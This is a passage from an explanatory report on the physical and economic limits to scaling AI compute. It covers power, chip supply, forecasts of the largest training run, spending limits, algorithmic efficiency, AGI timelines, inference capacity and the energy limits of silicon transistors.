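(The two halves of the table overlap, because the price of electricity normally includes the cost of the generators.)

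The more expensive generators cost an extra $3 billion. The site earns that much in three to four months, before subtracting running costs, so a developer gains if paying more lets it open half a year earlier. Older estimates are similar. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* compares a $3.5 billion gas plant with a $30 billion data centre. Epoch AI was less optimistic in 2024, when it expected power infrastructure to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030. That would make AI noticeably more expensive, but a company that can pay for the GPUs could probably pay for the power too.

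However, a low cost does not prove that supply can grow. The EUV machines needed to make a data centre's chips also cost little compared with the data centre itself, yet Patel expects them to become the main limit on AI. His stronger argument is that developers can generate power in many ways. A developer that cannot get a turbine can buy piston engines from a different company, whereas a chipmaker has no other supplier of EUV machines.

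If electricity makes up 6% of the cost of computing, transistors that halve electricity use would cut that cost by only 3%. The gain is larger where the power supply is fixed.

### China, the Gulf and orbit

As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It also finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. The main obstacles in the United States are getting grid connections, equipment and local consent.

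China added power capacity about eight times as fast as the United States in 2025, by Stonepeak's figures, but export controls limit the chips it can buy and make. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes China has about 15% of the world's AI computing. Plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, such as those SMIC makes at 7 nm, but it cannot make up for having too few chips.

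The Gulf states offer energy and capital, but they have to import chips and face a higher risk of war. Much of the region's oil and gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis there could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the worldwide buildout.

Musk wants to put data centres in orbit, where solar power is almost free and nobody needs a local permit. Patel does not expect this to make sense before 2030. Orbital data centres would save on power, a small part of the cost, but would use the same scarce chips. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need work after installation, from reseating to a return to the manufacturer, and this work would be far harder in space. If testing, packing and launching took six months, a chip would lose a tenth of a five-year working life. The satellites would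 also need fast laser links to work together, which cost more than the optical cables in a data centre. SpaceX, which would launch the satellites, is planning its $24 billion data centre in Texas.

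## Forecasts of the largest possible training run

Power limits are measured in gigawatts and chip limits in wafers, so forecasters compare them by converting each into the largest training run, in FLOP, that it would allow by a given year. In August 2024, Epoch AI did this for 2030 and estimated that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

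### Turning four limits into one number

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power from linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips available for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency wall | n/a | 3e30–1e32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. The ranges are 80% intervals, so Epoch AI gave the true value a 10% chance of being below each range and 10% of being above it.

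The tightest limit determines the size of a run, so each round of Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation calculates the largest run each limit would allow and keeps the smallest result. The typical result is therefore lower than the typical value for any single limit. For example, if power and chips each had a 50% chance of allowing a run of a given size, and the two were independent, there would be only a 25% chance that both would allow it.

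The inputs are related. An investment boom would probably expand both power and chip production, so Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between their growth rates. It also assumed that developers would train for longer if new chips improved slowly.

Epoch AI's estimate of the power available for one training run depends heavily on the share it assigns to a single company. It expected American data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to non-AI computing and 30 GW to AI. It assumed that the company with the largest share would have 33% of the AI power and use 80% of that for training, which gives about 8 GW for one run.

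The data limit is the least certain. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a 25-trillion-parameter model with 7.5e28 FLOP. Epoch AI thought images and video might triple the supply, but nobody knows how much text an image is worth in training. Sparse models with many experts may need more data. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates that a very sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text a few times with little loss and generate synthetic data, which Epoch AI left out of its estimate.

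Training compute would also reach Epoch AI's result of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 if it kept growing about fourfold each year, so Epoch AI concluded that the physical limits would let the trend continue until then. It did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Rebuilding the chip estimate

Epoch AI put world output of leading-edge wafers in early 2024 at 100,000 to 330,000 a month, growing 5% to 20% a year. That adds up to 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. It assumed that 20% of them would go to AI chips and that each would yield 28 working H100 dies. With 20 million wafers, a value near the middle of the range:

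20 million wafers × 20% × 28 dies ≈ 112 million dies

Later dies will be faster. If performance improves 44% a year, as Epoch AI assumed, the average die made between 2024 and 2029 is worth about 3.3 H100s. The world would then have about 370 million H100-equivalents, and one company could use this many for training:

370 million × 33% × 80% ≈ 98 million H100-equivalents

This is very close to Epoch AI's own central estimate of 100 million. Epoch AI assumed that training runs would last two to nine months. A run of about 130 days, or 11 million seconds, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation gives its central figure for the chip limit:

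100 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 11 million seconds ≈ 9e29 FLOP

Limits on packaging and HBM give a similar estimate. Epoch AI expected them to allow chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. If chipmakers made 2 million H100s in 2024 and raised output by 60% a year, while each chip improved by 44% a year, they would have made a total of about 230 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 and 530 million by the end of 2030.

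A six-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would need 16 million H100-equivalents. The central estimate of chip supply was well above that, so Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit.

### The forecast's record so far

| Input | Epoch AI's assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of TSMC's packaging capacity | 30–100% a year | About 90% a year from 2023 to 2026 |
| Growth in computing power of new chips | 1.9–2.9 times a year | 2.7 times in 2025 |
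| American AI data centres | 30 GW by 2030 | Over 28 GW forecast for 2026 |
| Largest campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 1.2–1.3 GW |
| Largest developer's share of AI chips | 10–40%, best guess 33% | 10–15% |
| Share of its computing used for training | 80% | Less than half |
| Length of a run | 2–9 months | About 2 months |

Supply has grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected, or faster. But annual growth in packaging capacity has slowed from roughly 160% in 2024 to an expected 43% in 2026.

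Chip output is also ahead of the pace needed to reach 370 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled that year. To reach 370 million, the stock would only have to multiply by 2.1 each year.

The assumptions about how companies would use the chips look too generous. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of its computing that year went to research and development, which includes experiments as well as training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI had put the share for training alone at 80%. It assumed that serving the previous year's models takes as much computing as training them did, and that computing for training then grows fourfold,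 so training uses four of every five units.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, says that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing while it is under way, compared with the 26% that the 2024 study assumed. At 2.5%, a stock of 370 million H100-equivalents would allow a run of about 8e28 FLOP, less than half of the headline forecast.

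Developers could raise that percentage. Transformer cites an estimate that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000, so it would have used much of the company's computing. Large runs have become easier to fit in as developers have acquired more computing. If Anthropic used 200,000 H100s to train Mythos, as the forum estimate assumes, it used about 17% of the computing Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025.

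A training run's total compute depends as much on its length as on the number of chips. The reports cited in *AI in 2030* suggest that frontier runs have settled at around two months. One reason not to train for much longer is that a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods. A two-month run needs more than twice as many chips as a 130-day run with the same total compute.

Sites are large enough for frontier training runs over the next few years. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. That is 4.7e27 FLOP a month, about what a single frontier run would use by then if training compute grew fourfold each year from Llama 3.1 405B.

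The size of actual training runs is harder to check. The same trend gives about 1.6e26 FLOP for mid-2025 and 6e26 for mid-2026. Grok 4 used an estimated 5e26 in 2025, and the forum estimates for Mythos are around 1e27, so the largest runs appear to be ahead of the trend. But Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and developers have disclosed little about how they trained their 2026 models.

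### Extending the trend in AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, measured how quickly the leading ones had grown, and extended those trends to June 2030.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2e20 FLOP/s | 2.5 times | 2e22 FLOP/s |
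| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6 times | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9 times | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 2 times | 9 GW |

The projected system could complete the following run in 130 days at 40% utilisation:

2e22 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 11 million seconds ≈ 9e28 FLOP

At 8-bit precision it could do about twice as much, which is close to Epoch AI's forecast of 2e29 FLOP. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, since both rely on similar trends and three of the paper's four authors worked at Epoch AI.

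Pilz and colleagues thought manufacturers could probably supply 2 million chips and investors could probably find $200 billion. They were more doubtful that a single site could get 9 GW of power, because no existing industrial site uses that much. They expected developers to divide large runs among several sites instead.

So far the largest sites are slightly ahead of this trend. Doubling every year from 300 MW in March 2025 gives about 950 MW in November 2026, compared with an estimated 1.2 to 1.3 GW at the largest sites. However, the data set covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

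Each year, these machines became only 2.5 times as powerful, while training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5. Longer runs and lower precision helped make up the difference. Developers cannot rely on either indefinitely, so to sustain that growth they will have to link more sites or build single sites faster than before.

### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI companies' total computing would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. Few investors would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, when they do not know whether it will earn its cost back. They are more likely to pay for a smaller expansion, see what the resulting products earn and then decide on the next one. Each step takes longer as the projects grow:

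| What a developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million–$1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

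Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, and this was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The delay would reduce average growth in spending to a factor of about 1.5 a year.

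The length of the delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so an estimate of five years assumes that the longer waits add up over several rounds of investment. Epoch AI does not show that calculation in detail. Elsewhere in the article, it gives eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says four months is also plausible.

Epoch AI also raises several objections to its own argument. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. They could also keep increasing the size of training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using more of their existing computing for training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that a government could use a national project to bring a run of the size expected at the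 end of the decade forward to the end of 2027.

Spending has not slowed yet. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Lead times are a bigger problem for manufacturers, who have to guess what demand will be when a new factory opens. AI developers may keep raising their budgets and still have to wait for chips.

### Spending that cannot keep multiplying

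Nesov compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for Abilene in 2026. Computing power increased about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.4 times a year, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. Nesov's estimates of the cost of one training system are:

| Year | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
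| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and thinks $770 billion is probably impossible unless AI becomes far more capable first. If budgets stopped growing after 2028, training compute would grow only as fast as it became cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

In the discussion below the post, one commenter estimated growth from chip supply instead. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and chips improved 1.2-fold a year, computing would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov reached the same rate by assuming that budgets rise by 10% a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Another commenter objected that chips might improve more slowly if chip designers had less money for research, so even 1.4-fold annual growth is not guaranteed.

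The argument depends on AI revenue. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Such growth makes a $140 billion system easier to finance, but a $770 billion system would still be hard to finance because the whole industry's capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year.

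Even if Nesov is right, the effect by 2030 would be moderate. A $140 billion system could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP in 2028. If the largest run then grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would still reach about 1e29 FLOP in 2030, half of Epoch AI's forecast. But Nesov also says a 2 GW site is more likely in 2028 than the 5 GW site such a system would need. That matches current plans, in which the largest site due that year will have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment.

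### Using up the room to grow

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than total supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%

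So they would use most of the world's AI computing within five years. If memory shortages held growth in total supply to 2.5 times a year, their share would reach 80% in about three years. Google, Meta and xAI also want more chips, so the available share would run out sooner.

After that, the leading developers' computing could grow only as fast as the total supply. For them to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

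It predicts that progress would continue past that point. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips to their existing stock, and each new generation would be better. A single training run also uses only a small part of its developer's computing. A developer could therefore take computing from experiments and serving customers to keep enlarging its biggest run for some time after its total share stopped growing.

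### What a slowdown would mean for 2030

If the largest run in early 2026 used 1e27 FLOP, as the forum estimates for Mythos suggest, the arguments above give these rough figures for early 2030:

| Assumption | Growth in the largest run | Size in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 4 times a year | 2.6e29 FLOP |
| Developers run out of room in 2029 | 4 times a year for three years, then 2.5 times | 1.6e29 FLOP |
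| Budgets stop growing after a $140 billion system in 2028 | 5e28 FLOP in 2028, then 1.4 times a year | 1e29 FLOP |
| Longer lead times slow spending from 2027 | 4 times for one year, then 2.1 times a year | 4e28 FLOP |
| Runs grow only as fast as the leading supercomputers | 2.5 times a year | 4e28 FLOP |

The fourth row combines spending that grows 1.5 times a year with chips whose computing per dollar grows 1.4 times a year. All the rows except the third depend on the estimate for Mythos, so if that run was half as large as estimated, their results would halve. In the slowest cases, the largest run in 2030 would still be about 40 times the size of the largest in 2026, compared with about 260 times if the trend continued.

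## From computing limits to dates for AGI

The largest training run in 2030 differs in size by a factor of six or seven between the scenarios. How much a smaller run would delay AGI depends on how quickly developers learn to get more from the same chips.

### Effective compute

Many forecasters treat progress as the product of two things:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

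Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of training compute an earlier method needed to reach a given level of capability, divided by the amount a developer needs now. Despite the name, it includes gains from better training data.

Suppose training compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency 3 times. Effective compute then grows 12 times a year, and a 1,000-fold gain takes:

log(1,000) ÷ log(12) ≈ 2.8 years

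If training compute doubles once a year instead of twice, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same gain takes 3.9 years, only about 13 months longer.

The 1,000-fold gain is just an illustration. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would take, or whether more of it would be enough.

### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how fast efficiency improves in pretraining, the main training run, with error bars ranging from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses that efficiency across all training improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

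The range is so wide because researchers have to infer efficiency from a small number of models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share methods and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the best models, capability also rose by 0.297 points a year more than the extra compute could explain. That gives:

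e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The answer depends heavily on which Llama models they use. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated a rate of 3.5 times a year from the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers catching up can train on the output of stronger models, an option not available to the first developer to reach a new level.

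Direct experiments give lower figures. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small models trained with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual inventions and extrapolated the results to larger models.

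| Source | Gain per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 | Small models, easy benchmarks |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Not given | Small models, extrapolated |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9–37 | Length of software tasks |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 | Combined benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2–50 | Ho's guess for all training |
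| MIRI | 60 times | Not given | Catching up with existing models |

The small experiments leave out reinforcement learning and private methods, so they probably understate progress at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year. They agree less than they seem to, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is about the cost of running models rather than training them.

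### Research experiments need chips too

The example above assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate when growth in compute slows. But researchers need chips to test new ideas, and some ideas show their value only in large models.

Gundlach and colleagues compared modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Together, the transformer and its later refinements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in very small models and 29 in somewhat larger ones. The total reduction, extrapolated to the typical scale of notable models in 2023, was a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which become more valuable as compute grows. Much of the apparently steady stream of inventions may therefore result from using a few of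 them on ever larger clusters.

If so, a chip shortage would slow efficiency gains as well. Researchers might also miss a good idea because its advantage would be too small to see in a test that uses little compute.

The evidence for this is limited. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. Researchers can test many data improvements on small models, so a compute shortage might affect that work less. But the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments mostly measured the effect of filtering the same web pages better, which developers can repeat only a limited number of times.

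This table shows how long a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would take under different assumptions. In the last row, efficiency growth halves along with compute growth, from 3 times a year to 1.7.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute grows 4 times a year | Compute grows 2 times a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times, independent of compute | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 0.4 years |
| 3 times, independent of compute | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 1.1 years |
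| 1.57 times, independent of compute | 3.8 years | 6.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 times, slowing with compute | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |

### How a slowdown could delay longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues make the assumption in the last row and apply it to time horizon, a measure of what AI agents can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon as the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.

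In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves through experiments that use chips. Ideas get harder to find, so efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, it follows that:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

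All the growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the number of compute doublings per year also halves the number of horizon doublings.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

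The paper also includes results under other assumptions. Giving human researchers a role makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the Llama and Qwen models used to test the theory showed some signs of diminishing returns to compute. If the projection includes those diminishing returns, even a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

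These delays depend on how far AI gets before 2028. According to the conversion formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's data, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. A one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, is 5.8 doublings away from that. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, agents would reach it around the beginning of 2029, which matches the trend date above. But METR's data suggest that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. At that rate, agents would reach a one-month horizon around July 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

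The faster progress also fits the theory poorly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing equivalent to 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing grew about fourfold each year, so it did not accelerate to match the shorter doubling time. Ho and colleagues think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably caused the faster progress. A new method can evidently speed up progress for a while without faster growth in compute.

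A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, AI progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn to use their newest clusters well, and they would still be finding better methods with the chips they already had.

### What different forecasters assume about hardware

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027, and progress accelerates. The scenario assumes that chips already built or on order are enough to automate research, and that the AI systems doing the research can then improve the software quickly without waiting for many more chips. If that is right, shortages later in the decade would limit how widely people can use AGI more than they would delay its arrival.

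Whether progress would accelerate depends on the returns to software research. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems. Ho reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. But even a million automated researchers would have to share the available chips for their experiments. The theory of Whitfill and colleagues rules out such an acceleration from the start. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought asks whether past efficiency gains would have come more slowly without the data-centre buildout. If so, acceleration is less likely.

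Some forecasters give software slightly more weight than hardware. In the LessWrong post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli guesses that efficiency improves 6.3-fold a year while compute grows 4.5-fold. On those figures, efficiency accounts for 55% of progress, and that share would continue even if training compute stopped growing, as long as efficiency does not depend on compute.

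The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nesov expects it from about 2028, when budgets can no longer keep multiplying. Nesov thinks AGI will either arrive during the present burst of growth or might take decades, partly because natural text would also have run out. A slowdown would therefore leave early forecasts for AGI almost unchanged and push later ones much further back.

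Nesov also doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning creates many new abilities. In one experiment, models trained this way did better than the original models when they had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the benchmark). This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The doubt now looks weaker, because Dwarkesh Podcast attributes many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, but the argument about budgets does not depend on Nesov being right about this.

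Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the main obstacle to AGI is the method. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. People learn a lot from what they see before they learn to speak, and LeCun wants AI systems to predict the important features of a scene instead of every pixel. If he is right, more chips would improve today's models without turning them into AGI, and a chip shortage would not delay AGI much. A shortage could still matter later, because a system that learned from video might need a lot of computing.

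These forecasters do not all mean the same thing by AGI, so their dates are only loosely comparable.

### Having enough chips to run it

A developer could train an AGI and still be unable to run many copies of it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much output the world's chips could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Epoch AI calculated how long the arithmetic and memory reads would take, then adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests of the previous version, which has the same design.

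The estimate covers the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold in its largest rack systems by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept. Dividing total output by 35 gives the number of copies that could work at the same time, where a copy means one continuous stream of output:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Copies on Blackwell chips | Copies on all AI chips |
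|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 430 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 36 million |

The last column assumes that the other 60% of computing power is equally good at inference, which overstates what older chips can do. It also counts some chips that were not yet installed. On the other hand, Epoch AI treats every request as new. An agent working on a long task can reuse its key-value cache, so the bottom row is probably too low for that kind of work.

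More capable models cost more to run. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Moonshot sells close to cost. GPT-5.5 would therefore cost nearly four times as much to run. At that cost, the world's chips could run about 10 million copies in the long-context case.

If the first AGI takes 100 times as much chip time per token as Kimi K2.6, the same chips could run about 14 million copies with short texts or 360,000 with long ones. Even 360,000 copies would be a very large research staff, but that is far fewer than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. AGI could therefore speed up AI research well before it did much of the world's other work.

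Demand is already growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, has grown about tenfold a year. It also estimates that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as Meta's employees or the heaviest users at Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Blackwell chips could not meet the higher figure with long texts. They could with 25,000-token texts, but at these growth rates demand would overtake supply in about five months. Starting from the lower figure, it would take about three years.

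There are signs of a compute shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic has reduced usage limits at peak hours, and that developers interpret rate limits and blocked third-party tools as evidence of a crunch. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary because companies are spending a trillion dollars or more on data centres and inference is becoming more efficient. He adds that the crunch in early 2026 came from a single use, software development. However, demand from other professions could prolong the shortage.

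Efficiency does make a large difference. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given capability about threefold each year. Combined with the growth in chips:

3.4 × 3 ≈ 10 times more capacity each year at a fixed level of capability

This is about as fast as demand is growing, though people use more tokens partly because models are getting cheaper. The most capable models can stay scarce even as models as capable as last year's best become plentiful. At that rate, an AGI that cost 100 times as much to run as Kimi K2.6 would become as plentiful as Kimi K2.6 is now after about two years. If chip capacity only doubled each year, it would take about two years and seven months.

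## How much further silicon chips can improve

Silicon chips get better every year, so a transistor made from a new material has to beat the silicon that will be on sale when the new transistor is ready for mass production. Physics limits how good silicon can become, and TSMC has published its plans up to 2029.

### Switching energy and the voltage floor

A transistor's gate and the wire attached to it hold electric charge, like a small capacitor. Charging them and then discharging them uses:

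energy = C × V²

Charging and discharging a circuit on a chip once uses energy equal to CV², where C is the circuit's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Half the energy turns into heat during charging and half during discharging. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, halving the voltage saves three-quarters of it, while halving the capacitance saves half.

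Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give figures for the H100. (CMOS is the standard kind of silicon logic, which pairs two complementary types of transistor.) They estimate that the chip has about 240 nm of wire per transistor, with a capacitance of 2e-10 farads per metre. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that wire takes:

2e-10 F/m × 2.4e-7 m × (0.7 V)² ≈ 2.4e-17 joules

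The leakage that stopped engineers from lowering the voltage further in the mid-2000s comes from the random thermal motion of electrons. A transistor turns off when its gate raises an energy barrier in the channel, but a few electrons always have enough energy to get over it. The number that do falls tenfold each time the barrier rises by:

(kT ÷ q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at room temperature

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. A transistor's on/off ratio is its current when on divided by its current when off. A ratio of 10,000 is four tenfold steps, so the gate voltage must change by at least 240 millivolts. The transistor also needs some voltage to carry a useful current when on. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and 0.3 volts to deliver enough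 current.

Designers can run a chip at a lower voltage by making its transistors turn on sooner, but each 60-millivolt reduction made this way multiplies leakage by at least ten. Leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nm, and forecasters in the early 2000s expected it to exceed switching power. That didn't happen, largely because chipmakers moved to the FinFET, a transistor with much lower leakage. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts, though, and the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use projects a fall to only 0.6 volts by 2037, which would save about a quarter of the switching energy.

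The 60-millivolt limit applies to any transistor that works by raising a barrier against thermally excited electrons, whatever its channel is made of. A new channel material can bring very short transistors closer to the limit, but going below it requires a different switching mechanism. Some researchers propose ferroelectric insulators for this purpose.

### Landauer's bound and the room that remains

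The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

kT × ln 2 ≈ 2.9e-21 joules at room temperature

(Ho and colleagues give 4e-21 J, which is kT without the ln 2. This hardly affects their estimate, because it is based on a wide range of switching energies.) The 240 nm of wire in the example above uses about 8,000 times this minimum.

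Practical chips cannot get close to Landauer's bound. Thermal motion would constantly flip bits stored with so little energy, so reliable storage takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much. A chip has to charge its wires as well as its transistors, and each arithmetic operation involves many switches. In principle, "reversible" circuits could recover most of the energy instead of turning it into heat, but would need very different designs.

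To estimate how far ordinary silicon chips could go, Ho and colleagues added up the minimum energy for the transistors and the wires in one 4-bit operation:

transistor energy = energy per switch × number of switches

wire energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × V²

They judged leakage small enough to leave out, gave each input a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation.

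| Input | Most optimistic | Least optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3e-20 J | 1e-18 J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2e-11 F | 2e-10 F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The estimated number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which takes about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of them switch at any one time. The upper figure assumes that most of them switch and that control circuits increase the total tenfold.

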